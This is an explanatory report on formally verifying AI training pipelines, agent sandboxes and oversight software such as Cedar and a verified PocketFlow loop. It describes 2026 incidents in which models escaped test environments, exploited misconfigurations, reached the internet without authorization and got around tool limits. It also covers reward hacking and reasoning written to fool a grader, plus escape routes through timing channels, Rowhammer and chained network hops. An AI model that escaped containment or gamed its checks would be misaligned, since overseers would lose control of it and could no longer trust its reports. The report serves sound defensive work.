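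Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a precision problem in the sampling code. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. When compiled for the TPU, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the errors appeared also depended on unrelated operations nearby and on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the method.

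This happened while Claude was answering users, but reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of sampling code to generate a model's attempts at a task. An exact version has a simple specification: it returns k tokens, and no token left out is more likely than any token returned. Whether a proof would have caught the bug depends on what it covered:

- **The source code:** a proof would have succeeded and the bug would have remained, because the compiler introduced it.
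- **The compiled program:** a proof attempt would have failed and so revealed the bug, but someone would first have needed a formal model of the TPU's instructions. Anthropic's later no-crash proofs work this way for RISC-V, a much simpler target.
- **Equivalence over the real numbers:** a proof could have missed the precision problem altogether, since the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of a probability are the same real number.

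The approximate operation is harder to specify. A contract that allows the operation to miss some of the most likely tokens also allows some bad results, unless it includes a firm requirement, such as always returning the single most likely token.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and EPFL to build software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds it. Its stated concerns are attacks that make the service unavailable and leaks between customers whose queries share a GPU. Guarantees against those would not stop a compiler from dropping a token, so whether Keystone can rule out such errors depends on how much of the arithmetic its specifications cover.

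### Splitting a model across many GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so training frameworks split the work across several. To multiply the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4), one GPU can compute 1 × 3 = 3 and another 2 × 4 = 8. The GPUs then exchange results and add them, so both have 11. If a programmer leaves out the exchange, the GPUs continue with 3 and 8, and nothing crashes. If the program repeats the exchange and addition, both continue with 22.

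When training is distributed, the property to prove is that the divided computation is mathematically equivalent to the original. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), *TrainVerify* proves this for plans that distribute the training of a language model, using a description of the undivided model as its specification. To handle the largest models, it works through the plan in stages and substitutes smaller arrays for the real ones.

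Other tools apply rewrite rules that never change a result, such as splitting a matrix product into a sum of smaller products, until the two computations match. If a necessary rule is missing, the tool cannot confirm a true equivalence. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* therefore presents a method that discovers new rules as it compares versions of the same model written for different frameworks.

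This kind of proof suits the problem because the undivided model can serve as the specification, as the original code did for Rust's `LinkedList`. But "mathematically equivalent" again means equivalent over the real numbers. The proofs also cover only the plan and assume that the GPUs and the network carry it out correctly. Wen and colleagues test part of that assumption separately by running each communication operation on the machines and comparing every GPU's result with a value computed from the operation's definition.

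The order of events also makes training pipelines hard to verify. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) gives an example in which several workers train in parallel and share a counter. A worker whose loss falls below a threshold reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. If two workers both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, when the count should be 7. The coordinator, which waits for the counter to reach a target, may then never stop the training.

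To reproduce this bug, a tool has to find an input that pushes the loss below the threshold and make two workers collide within a few instructions. Solvers have difficulty finding the input because the loss involves exponentials and logarithms, which they cannot handle in general. Random testing rarely produces the collision. In the proposed system, a language model chooses which orders of events to try first, a solver handles the simpler conditions, and a random search looks for the input. The system can find such bugs but cannot prove that none exist.

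Proving that the bug is absent is easier, because the loss doesn't matter. The proof only has to show that no other worker can access the counter between the read and the write, which the programmer can guarantee by combining the two into one indivisible operation.

### What reward code may read

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a short program, such as a set of tests, or another model. Developers sometimes need to keep certain text from the grader. For instance, if the grader scored the reasoning a model writes before its answer, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, and people could no longer use that reasoning to find out what the model was doing.

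"The reward code never reads the reasoning" is an information-flow property. It requires that any two attempts with the same task and final answer get the same reward, even if their reasoning differs, as long as the grader uses the same random numbers for both. Computer scientists call this noninterference, and researchers have proved a property of this form for seL4.

Noninterference compares two runs, so a single run can't show whether the code satisfies it. A tester can change the reasoning and run the grader again, but will find a violation only if that change affects the score. Random edits will rarely reveal a forgotten line of code that deducts a point whenever one particular word appears anywhere in the attempt, but a proof covers every possible text.

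Such a proof need not be difficult. If the grader runs in a separate process and receives only the task and the answer, its reward cannot depend on anything else. The proof then has to cover only the isolation of the process and the code that extracts the answer. The grader can even be a neural network, because the proof does not have to cover how it reaches its judgement. Of the properties of a training pipeline, this one probably adds the most safety relative to the effort of proving it.

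The specification still needs care. Suppose the model writes a marker when it finishes reasoning, and the code treats everything after the first marker as the answer. If the model wrote the marker too early and kept reasoning, the grader would see that reasoning. The proof would still hold, because the code would count the extra text as part of the answer. Developers also often penalise long attempts, which makes the reward depend on the length of the reasoning. They would have to include an exception for this in the specification and state exactly how much the reward may depend on that length.

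No proof about the reward code can rule out a further, indirect effect. Because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, training that rewards answers for looking harmless may also change the reasoning, even if the grader never reads it.

### Data and checkpoints

Data handling and checkpoint storage have the most exact specifications, since neither has to involve rounding. Before training on a conversation, the pipeline adds markers to show who is speaking, converts the text to tokens and labels the tokens that the model should learn to predict. If it labels the user's messages by mistake, the model learns to imitate users. Wen and colleagues run every conversation through the framework's code and require the tokens and labels to match the official format exactly. A deductive verifier could prove a related property for all possible conversations, for example that every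 labelled token comes from one of the assistant's messages.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot reliably learn which data a training run used by examining the finished model, because there are basic limits on how well anyone can tell from a model whether it trained on a particular record. The paper instead proposes a zero-knowledge proof, produced during training, that ties the run to a declared dataset and policy without revealing the data. Like the witness of a certifying algorithm, the proof applies to a single run, and other evidence is still needed to show that the declared data is what the developer says it is.

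The basic property of checkpointing is that saving a state and then loading it returns the same state, much like lean-zip's theorem about compression. Wen and colleagues require every bit to match on every GPU. They also fill the model with invalid numbers before loading, so any weight the loader skips stands out. To test whether a finished model exports correctly, they train for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and then require the exported weights to equal the originals.

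A full proof would also have to cover a machine that fails halfway through saving. This is possible, as FSCQ, a file system verified in Rocq in 2015, comes with a proof that it recovers correctly from crashes. It is less obvious what the saved state should include. To resume, a run needs the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of its random number generators and its position in the data. If a developer leaves the position off the list, the code can restore everything on the list correctly and still train on the same data twice.

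Saved weights also need protection from theft and tampering. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that would run models and could withstand the most capable state attackers. Each facility would be divided into zones that communicate through one-way links and formally verified protocols. These protocols would protect the weights after training, but could not detect errors already introduced by the training pipeline.

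### A correct pipeline and a well-behaved model

If developers proved every property in the table, the pipeline would format the data as specified, compute the right gradients, keep the reasoning away from the grader and restore its checkpoints perfectly. The resulting model could still be dishonest or dangerous, because these properties describe only the training procedure. For example, if the reward is 1 whenever a program passes a fixed set of tests, a model may learn to write programs that recognise those tests and return the expected answers, and a verified pipeline would reinforce this behaviour.

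Predicting what a training procedure will produce is far harder than checking that the code follows the procedure. Wen and colleagues have exact rules for most parts of a run, but they require only that the whole run follow its recipe and train stably to the end. In the slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) describes training as "highly non-deterministic" and notes that trained models give only probabilistic guarantees. A good model also doesn't show that its pipeline was correct. Developers trained many useful models with the averaging bug, which is partly why the bug lasted so long.

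A verified pipeline may be most useful for diagnosing failures. Selsam and colleagues observe that bugs in machine-learning code persist because developers can blame any disappointing result on noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical trouble. Safety researchers face the same uncertainty. If a model begins to hide its intentions during training, the cause might be the reward its developers chose, or a bug that let the grader read the model's reasoning. If the developers had proved that the grader could not read the reasoning, they would know to examine the reward.

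## Can the sandboxes that hold AI agents be verified?

The code at the centre of a sandbox, which keeps one program's memory separate from another's, is some of the most thoroughly verified software. Researchers have proved isolation for the seL4 microkernel, and AWS has proved it for the component that separates customers' virtual machines on its newest processors. Most such proofs leave out timing and faulty hardware, and none of them shows that the sandbox's network rules are right. Most of the containment failures that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 happened because someone had set up the network wrongly or had deliberately given the model internet access, not because the isolation layer failed.

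### What isolation means

A sandbox has to guarantee integrity, meaning that the agent can change only what it is allowed to change. It also has to guarantee confidentiality, meaning that information the agent is not allowed to read cannot influence what it sees.

Integrity is the simpler of the two to write down. Let s be the state of the computer before the agent takes a step, s′ the state afterwards, and W the set of memory locations the agent may write to. Integrity requires that

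s′(ℓ) = s(ℓ) for every location ℓ outside W

Confidentiality takes more care, because an agent can learn a secret without ever reading it. Write s ≈ t if the agent sees the same thing in states s and t. Noninterference, the property that would keep a grader from being influenced by a model's reasoning, then requires that

if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t)

for every pair of states s and t. As with a loop invariant, induction does the rest. If two runs look the same to the agent at the start, they look the same after any number of steps, however much the secrets in them differ.

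Suppose a computer runs two processes, an agent and a vault that holds a secret bit k. One page of memory is free, and either process may request it, but the vault takes it only when k is 1.

| | Run with k = 0 | Run with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One page free | One page free |
| The vault's step | Leaves the page | Takes the page |
| The agent requests a page | Request succeeds | Request fails |

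The agent now knows k. The condition fails at the agent's own step. Just before that step, the two states look the same to the agent because it cannot see how many pages are free, but just after it they look different. Giving each process its own reserve of memory fixes this, because the vault's choices then no longer affect the agent's request.

A completely closed sandbox would be useless, since the agent has to hand over its work. The policy therefore lists the permitted flows of information, and the proof rules out all others. The proof does not cover what the agent sends through a permitted channel, such as an answer that persuades someone to run harmful code.

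### What researchers proved about seL4

In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that permits certain operations on that object. The first seL4 proof, in 2009, showed that the kernel's C code follows a mathematical description of its intended behavior. In 2011, researchers proved integrity. If a policy fits the initial distribution of capabilities, the kernel makes a change for a program only if the policy allows that change, and programs cannot acquire authority beyond the policy. A proof of noninterference followed in 2013.

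The researchers proved these properties about the mathematical description and then carried them over to the C code. Integrity carries over directly because the code does only what the description allows, but confidentiality can be lost in this step. For example, if the description allows a call to return either 0 or 1, code that always returns the secret bit k follows the description and still leaks the secret. The researchers therefore had to remove such free choices from the description before they could prove noninterference.

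seL4 also avoids the leak in the example above by design, because its kernel has no shared pool of memory. Programs pay for everything they ask the kernel to create out of memory they already hold.

The noninterference theorem has demanding conditions:

- The kernel runs on one processor core.
- Each partition gets the same time slots whatever the others do.
- Device interrupts are off, apart from the timer.
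- Untrusted devices cannot write directly to memory.
- The boot code, the handwritten assembly and the hardware all work as assumed.

A server that runs hundreds of agents uses many cores and receives constant interrupts from its network cards. The theorem applies to a much more restricted machine than most developers would choose to run those agents.

### Verified hypervisors

Agents also tend to need a full operating system with compilers and a browser, which a microkernel alone does not provide. Developers therefore often run Linux in a virtual machine and rely on a hypervisor, the software that shares one computer among several virtual machines, to isolate that virtual machine from the rest of the system.

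A hypervisor separates memory with translation tables. Each virtual machine numbers its pages from 0, and a table that it cannot change maps those numbers to real pages:

| | Page 0 | Page 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine A | Real page 7 | Real page 3 |
| Virtual machine B | Real page 4 | Real page 9 |

As long as no real page appears in both rows, A cannot access B's memory. The invariant must also prevent virtual machines from accessing the tables, because if A could write to the page that holds its own table, it could give itself any page.

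The proof then has to show that the starting state keeps guests away from the hypervisor's memory and that every command preserves this separation. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes a study that used CBMC to check both properties for two hypervisors, Xen and ShadowVisor, but on simplified C models rather than the hypervisors themselves. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) lists other projects that worked on real code, including an effort to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V and a Rocq proof of CertiKOS, a research hypervisor. Researchers later extended the CertiKOS work to multicore processors.

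AWS has taken this into large-scale commercial use. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component, written in Rust, inside the hypervisor that runs its cloud. It controls the translation tables, so a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor should not be able to break isolation. According to AWS, every instance with a Graviton5 processor now uses it. Slides from AWS (2026) list what the company says it has proved:

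- The engine never misuses memory or stops with a runtime error.
- It enforces isolation as its specification describes.
- No information flows between virtual machines without authorization.

Unlike the researchers who wrote the Java and Go proofs, AWS's engineers planned for verification of the Nitro Isolation Engine from the start. AWS's announcement to researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, puts the Isabelle models and proofs at around 260,000 lines, and the later slides give 330,000. The PLDI tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls the engine a minimal trusted computing base.

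AWS is describing its own product, but its account is still the best evidence that an isolation proof can keep up with a production system. Graviton5 is a CPU rather than a GPU, but this is a minor limit. The code a model writes is what needs the sandbox, and it usually runs on a CPU even if the model runs on GPUs elsewhere. The more important limit is that the proof covers only separation between virtual machines, so it doesn't protect two agents in the same virtual machine from each other.

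### Firecracker and WebAssembly

Firecracker, also from AWS, creates very small virtual machines in a fraction of a second, which makes it popular for running untrusted code, including code that agents write. Its developers use the bounded model checker Kani on selected parts, such as the code that limits each virtual machine's disk and network traffic. Kani found a rounding error there that let a virtual machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Most of the findings in Java's library were about as minor.

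These checks leave out KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on for isolation. Researchers at Columbia University restructured KVM so that a core of a few thousand lines controls virtual machines' memory. They proved in Rocq that this core protects the virtual machines even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux. However, this is a research version, and ordinary Linux servers run the standard, unverified one.

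WebAssembly, a program format that browsers and some cloud services use, isolates programs without virtual machines. Each program gets one block of memory and refers to locations in it with 32-bit numbers. The system reserves 4 GB of addresses for the block, so no 32-bit number can point outside it. This works only if the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code handles those numbers correctly.

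In 2023, developers of the Cranelift compiler fixed a bug that could let a sandboxed program reach memory outside its assigned block. Suppose a program multiplies 2<sup>30</sup> by 8 and uses the result as an address. In 32-bit arithmetic the product wraps around to 0, which is inside the block. In some cases Cranelift left the multiplication to the processor's 64-bit address calculation, where the product is 2<sup>33</sup>, or 8 GB past the start of the block. The bug in Java's binary search was the opposite error, a sum that wrapped around when it should not have.

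Researchers have addressed such bugs in two ways. The vWasm project proved that everything its compiler produces stays inside the sandbox. VeriWasm instead checks each compiled program and rejects it unless it can prove that every memory access stays in bounds, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This applies the idea behind certifying algorithms to machine code. Neither approach covers the functions that a WebAssembly program uses to open files or contact the network, and a mistake in those could let a program escape without any memory error. Another project, WaVe, has verified a runtime that provides these functions.

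### The flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier

Linux also has a sandbox inside its kernel. This system, eBPF, lets people load small programs into the running kernel, mostly to monitor activity or filter network traffic. A faulty program there could take over the machine, so Linux first checks each one with the eBPF verifier.

The verifier calculates the range of values each number in the program could have. Suppose a program keeps only the lowest four bits of i, then reads entry i of a table with 16 entries. The verifier calculates that i is between 0 and 15 and allows the read. It needs a rule for how each operation changes the range. If one rule is wrong, the verifier may calculate that i is at most 15 when it can be larger, and accept a program that reaches kernel memory outside the table. This is a soundness bug, like those in Lean's kernel, because the checker accepts a false claim.

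On 2 December 2026, Anthropic reported soundness bugs in the eBPF verifier. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number at more than 100. Claude found them by attempting informal correctness proofs, without a proof checker. It argued step by step that the code was right and investigated each step that failed.

Anthropic's benchmark suggests that informal proofs suited the eBPF verifier because its main rule is easy to state. Each range the verifier computes must contain every value that can actually occur. In tests on 21 known bugs, informal proofs found eight when the model had to work out what rule the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule (summarised in Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*).

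The number is alarming, but not every soundness bug can be used to attack a machine, and many versions of Linux let only administrators load eBPF programs. Faisal mentions one bug that has an official vulnerability number, and developers have fixed it. Anyone who runs agents on Linux should still deny them permission to load these programs. In the long run, the verifier itself needs to be proved correct. The tool Agni translates the verifier's range rules from C into logic and uses a solver to check them, but those rules are only a small part of the verifier.

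### Timing, faults and firmware

A noninterference proof compares states in a model of the computer, and most such models omit clocks and caches (the small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data). Suppose the vault reads enough data whenever k is 1 to push the agent's data out of a shared cache. The agent's next read then returns the same value but takes noticeably longer. The model doesn't include this delay, so the proof can't rule out the leak. If the vault leaks one bit every hundredth of a second this way, the agent can receive a 256-bit key in less than three seconds.

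Researchers can add caches to the model, and *Secure System Virtualization* mentions a proof of isolation for an idealized hypervisor with caches included. Real processors are harder to model because their makers do not publish everything that affects timing. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, exploited traces that processors leave in the cache when they begin executing instructions and then cancel them. seL4's developers have proposed dividing the caches between partitions and clearing other shared state at every switch, but this requires processors that can clear all of that state.

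Timing channels are a smaller problem for containing an agent than for protecting secrets from it. Information passes through a timing channel only if a program on the receiving end measures the timing, so an agent could use one to steal a key but would have trouble using one to reach the internet.

Hardware faults threaten containment more directly. In some memory chips, reading the same row many times can flip bits in neighbouring rows (Rowhammer). A location outside W can then change without any instruction writing to it, which violates the integrity condition. If the flipped bit is in a translation table, a virtual machine may gain access to a page that doesn't belong to it. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that memory keeps what programs store in it no longer holds.

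Proofs about a hypervisor also assume that the firmware, the software built into the machine, started it correctly, so a hypervisor with a correct proof could still be running on a compromised machine. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Faisal reports a flaw in Caliptra, a chip security project, that could have let a compromised component run unverified firmware.

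### Proving that no route exists

Even a perfect hypervisor forwards every packet that its policy permits. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about a system should count as no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, the claim that an agent cannot reach the internet depends on the network settings as much as on the isolation layer. Verifying the hypervisor adds little support for this claim if nobody has checked the settings.

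Sending test packets is an unreliable way to check a sandbox's firewall. An ordinary packet has a source address, a destination address, two port numbers and a protocol, which together allow 2<sup>104</sup> combinations, and the firewall might let through only a few that nobody thought to try. AWS has tools that translate a network's firewall rules and routing tables into logic, then use a solver to check whether any packet could get from one place to another. AWS researchers described one of these tools, Tiros, in 2019.

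Take a sandbox with these two rules, where 10.0.0.0/8 stands for all addresses whose first 8 bits match those of 10.0.0.0, in other words those beginning with 10:

- **Firewall:** allow a packet if its destination is in 10.0.0.0/8 and its port is 443.
- **Routing:** if the destination is in 10.0.0.0/8, keep the packet inside the network. Otherwise send it to the internet.

The solver looks for a destination d and a port p such that

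(d is in 10.0.0.0/8 and p = 443) and (d is not in 10.0.0.0/8)

No such d exists, and this contradiction proves that the sandbox has no route to the internet. If someone types 10.0.0.0/0 in the firewall rule, the /0 means that no bits have to match, so the rule covers every address. The solver then finds a packet that gets out, for example one to 203.0.113.7 on port 443, and the developer can see what is wrong before any agent runs.

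A direct route is not the only way out, because the agent might take over a machine that has more access than it does. Suppose the permitted connections form this chain:

sandbox → package store → build server → internet

An agent that took over the package store would still not have reached the internet. But if someone later lets the package store fetch updates directly, compromising it is enough to reach the internet, and a check for a direct route from the sandbox will still find none. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter requirement that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service should give unauthorized access to the internet. In a chain like this one, that means every path from the sandbox to the internet must pass through at least two other services. A program can check this on a map of the permitted connections,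 provided the map is complete.

Such proofs take far less work than a proof about a hypervisor, because the rules are short and the solver runs without human help. But they hold only if the tool's model of the network is right, and someone has to repeat the check whenever a setting changes. A tool for one company's cloud also cannot check an environment that somebody else runs.

### The containment failures of 2026

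| Incident | What went wrong | Proof that could have applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models got past the controls that isolated them | Isolation, if it covered the flawed component |
| Anthropic, four cases disclosed in July and September | A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake | Configuration |
| UK AI Security Institute, August | A model misused internet access it was meant to have | Neither |
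| OpenAI, September | A model exploited a configuration error | Configuration |
| Anthropic, October report | Models took unintended actions, some on real websites | Mostly neither |

The clearest case of a breached sandbox is the July incident, in which OpenAI's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the escape to a previously unknown vulnerability. Whether a proof would have prevented the escape depends on where the flaw was. OpenAI later removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research environment, so some of the danger probably came from software around the sandbox, which a proof about a hypervisor would not cover.

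Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's models did not technically escape from anything, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. That statement was in effect a specification, and nobody had confirmed that the environment met it. If the partner had tried to prove that the configuration met it, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake.

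Searching for these cases afterwards took much more work than checking the network settings before the tests, which would have covered every run at once. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. After discovering a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on the network settings as its only layer of defence, and it now asks its partners to verify the settings before every evaluation.

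In the British case, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and it took unauthorized actions there. The network was set up as intended, so a proof of its configuration would have succeeded.

In OpenAI's second incident, monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and published its account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November. Proof could have caught the error if it was in something like a firewall rule, but catching a wrong permission inside an application would have required a proof about that application. OpenAI now has teams of its models try to escape its sandboxes. This is a demanding test,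 but like fuzzing, it cannot show that no way out exists, and OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are unbreakable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour with minimal effects. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Isolation helps little when an agent is meant to use the web, because no firewall rule can distinguish a form the agent should submit from one it should not. The software that authorizes individual actions has to make that decision. In a fourth type of case, Claude got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. A proof about that tool might have applied, but only if its specification covered every address the tool ends up contacting, not just the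 one in the agent's request.

Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests supports the same conclusion. In tests that ran inside its sandbox software, the review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to harm outside the sandbox. However, these are a handful of incidents that two companies chose to describe, and they may not be typical. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

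On this evidence, a developer with limited time should prove the network configuration correct first, because that is quick and would have applied to more of the known failures than isolation proofs would. Isolation proofs will probably matter more later. Once the easy mistakes are fixed, an agent can escape only by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox itself, and models are becoming good at finding such flaws, with some able to find more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier.

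## Can the software that oversees AI be verified?

Much of the software that oversees AI follows exact rules, so developers can prove useful things about it. AWS has proved that a model of its authorization language, Cedar, denies every request that no policy permits. Two researchers have proved that a small agent framework lets through only permitted actions, whatever the AI proposes. But some oversight software uses another AI model to make the decision. Developers can then prove that the software calls this model and enforces its decisions, but not that those decisions are correct.

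Suppose a shop's support agent wants to issue a refund. The request should pass a permission check, and perhaps a monitor, before it reaches the payment system. A log should record it, and staff should be able to stop the agent. Each of these components has a property that someone could prove:

| Component | Provable property | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | No action runs unless a policy permits it | Is the policy right? |
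| Routing | No action reaches a tool except through the check | Can the tool do more than the check sees? |
| Recording | The log never loses an entry | Are the entries true? |
| Monitoring | No action runs without the monitor's approval, and silence counts as refusal | Is the monitor's judgement right? |
| Halting | The model produces no output later than a fixed time after a stop order | Will anyone give the order soon enough? |

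### How Cedar decides a request

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain actions. In a to-do-list application, one policy might permit users to do anything with lists they own, while another forbids interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that AWS's developers wrote the language twice. The version that applications run is 15,693 lines of Rust. The other is a model in Lean of only 1,673 lines, which leaves out optimizations, detailed error messages and the parser. The Lean model serves as the specification, and the team proved seven properties of it:

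1. If any forbid policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
2. If no permit policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
3. If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy applied.
4. The order of the policies makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
5. To save time, Cedar can consider only the policies relevant to a request, and the decision stays the same.
6. A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
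7. Every function terminates.

The first three properties nearly restate the code, and their proofs are short. The validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. Work on its proof also exposed four bugs, including an endless loop that random testing had missed.

The team tested whether the Rust code agrees with the Lean model. They did not try to prove the Rust code correct, because in 2024 they considered the available tools too limited for this kind of program.

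### Comparing the model with the production code

Every day, AWS runs both versions on millions of random inputs. Purely random policies would mostly refer to users and resources that do not exist, so a program called a generator builds each input in stages:

1. It creates a schema, which lists the kinds of users, actions and resources in an imaginary application.
2. It creates data that fits the schema.
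3. It creates policies and requests that refer to that data.
4. The Lean and Rust versions both process the result, and the test compares their answers.

These comparisons had exposed ten bugs by 2024. Some were trivial, such as a function with different names in the two versions. A more serious bug was that the Rust version accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers, in which 010 means 8. One program might then read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1 and another as 10.0.0.1, which matters if a policy admits only addresses inside a company's network. Another bug was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid address. Tests of the Rust code alone found 11 more bugs, most of them by printing a policy, reading it back and checking that it had not changed.

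Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. In one, the Rust version implemented the `in` operator incorrectly. Policies use `in` to test whether a user belongs to a group, so an error there could give access to people who shouldn't have it. The test generator had never produced an input that exposed the bug.

Good generators take a lot of work to write and maintain. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cedar team needed about six months to write a working draft of its generator, and has changed it in 39 of the 41 months since its release. A generator can also be badly skewed without anyone noticing. For example, one that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 for as long as a coin lands heads can produce any whole number, but it exceeds 30 only about once in two billion attempts.

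Ng and colleagues derived a new generator from a formal description of valid Cedar policies and proved how often it produces certain inputs. Cedar's validator checks a policy once for each valid combination of user type, action and resource type. One of their proofs shows that at least 27% of the generated schemas have more than one such combination, if the generator's settings allow it. This rules out one way in which millions of tests could all miss the same bug, but it doesn't show that the Rust code is correct.

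### Correct decisions about the wrong request

Since March 2026, AWS has offered Cedar as a control on AI agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and blocks it unless a policy permits it. Administrators can describe a policy in plain English and have a language model translate it into Cedar.

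Cedar has no loops, so a solver can analyse policies for every possible request. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes a verified compiler that translates policies into logic for this purpose. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that allows discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless they include limited editions. Someone then changes the exception to "unless they include limited editions and exceed 200 items". The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one did not. The analysis reports that the new version permits more, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The same analysis finds policies that can never apply and policies that always do. It cannot detect that an administrator who typed a refund limit of $5,000 meant $500,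 because both are sensible policies.

Developers also have to understand how Cedar handles errors. According to its security guide, Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. Suppose a shop permits refunds but forbids those above $500, and the forbid policy misspells the name of the amount field. Cedar ignores that policy and allows a refund of $900. Property 1 still holds, because the misspelled policy never applied. The validator would catch the misspelling, but its guarantee covers only requests and data that match the schema.

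Attackers can sometimes interfere with that data. The security company Aikido (2026) describes a flaw in the Go version of Cedar that discarded most of a record's fields if the record contained two particular keys. An attacker who could supply such a record might make a policy fail and so change the decision.

A flaw in software that connects Cedar to web applications shows how a correct decision can still let an attacker through. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes an application with two kinds of request. `GET /users` lists every user and is for administrators only, while `GET /users/{id}` shows a single user and is open to anyone who has logged in. An attacker sends `GET /users/?x=1`:

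| Software | How it reads the request | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The connecting software | Show the user whose ID is `?x=1` | Asks Cedar about the lenient rule, and Cedar allows it |
| The web framework | List all users, with an extra setting `x=1` | Returns the whole list |

Cedar evaluated one request correctly, but the application carried out a different one. The flaw has a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and the developers have fixed it. No proof about Cedar could have prevented it. The property to prove is that the application runs the same action that the software checked. The simplest way to ensure this is probably to interpret each request once and pass the result to both the check and the tool.

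### PocketFlow and the agent that may propose anything

Routing also requires that an agent have no way around the check. AWS's policies apply only to calls that go through its gateway, so an agent with another connection to a tool could avoid them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check's location determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block.

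Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, put the check in the agent framework, the program that receives a model's output and carries out the actions it requests. They chose PocketFlow, a very small framework, and verified its central loop in Dafny. The loop accepts four types of action, and the proof guarantees three things about what the loop does with them:

- The agent reads files only inside its workspace.
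- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

The proof assumes nothing about the AI. In Dafny, the AI appears as a method with no body, which may return any value of type `Action`. Dafny must therefore prove the guarantees for every possible sequence of actions, including one chosen by a hostile and highly capable model.

The proof compares two descriptions of the system. The abstract one says which events may happen, and the detailed one describes how the loop works. If the agent asks to read a file outside the workspace, for instance, both respond with an event that has no effect. The argument, called a refinement proof, has four parts:

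1. The abstract system obeys the policy at every step, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. The two systems start in matching states.
3. From matching states, the same action leads to matching events and matching new states. In other words, the abstract system can copy every step that the detailed one takes.
4. Whenever an abstract step obeys the policy, the matching detailed step does too.

By induction, the detailed system obeys the policy for as long as it runs. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python. The guarantee applies to this compiled version, not to the original PocketFlow.

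### A safeguard against empty specifications

Language models wrote the specification, the detailed description and the proof. A model with access to the code may write a specification that merely restates what the code does, which the code would satisfy even if it were wrong. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney gave the step that writes the safety property only a description of the interface and a general template, not the implementation. Later steps have access to the code but cannot change the property.

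Two further checks test for vacuous proofs by deliberately damaging the proof. One removes most of the invariant, the other inserts a plausible mistake, and Dafny must reject both altered proofs.

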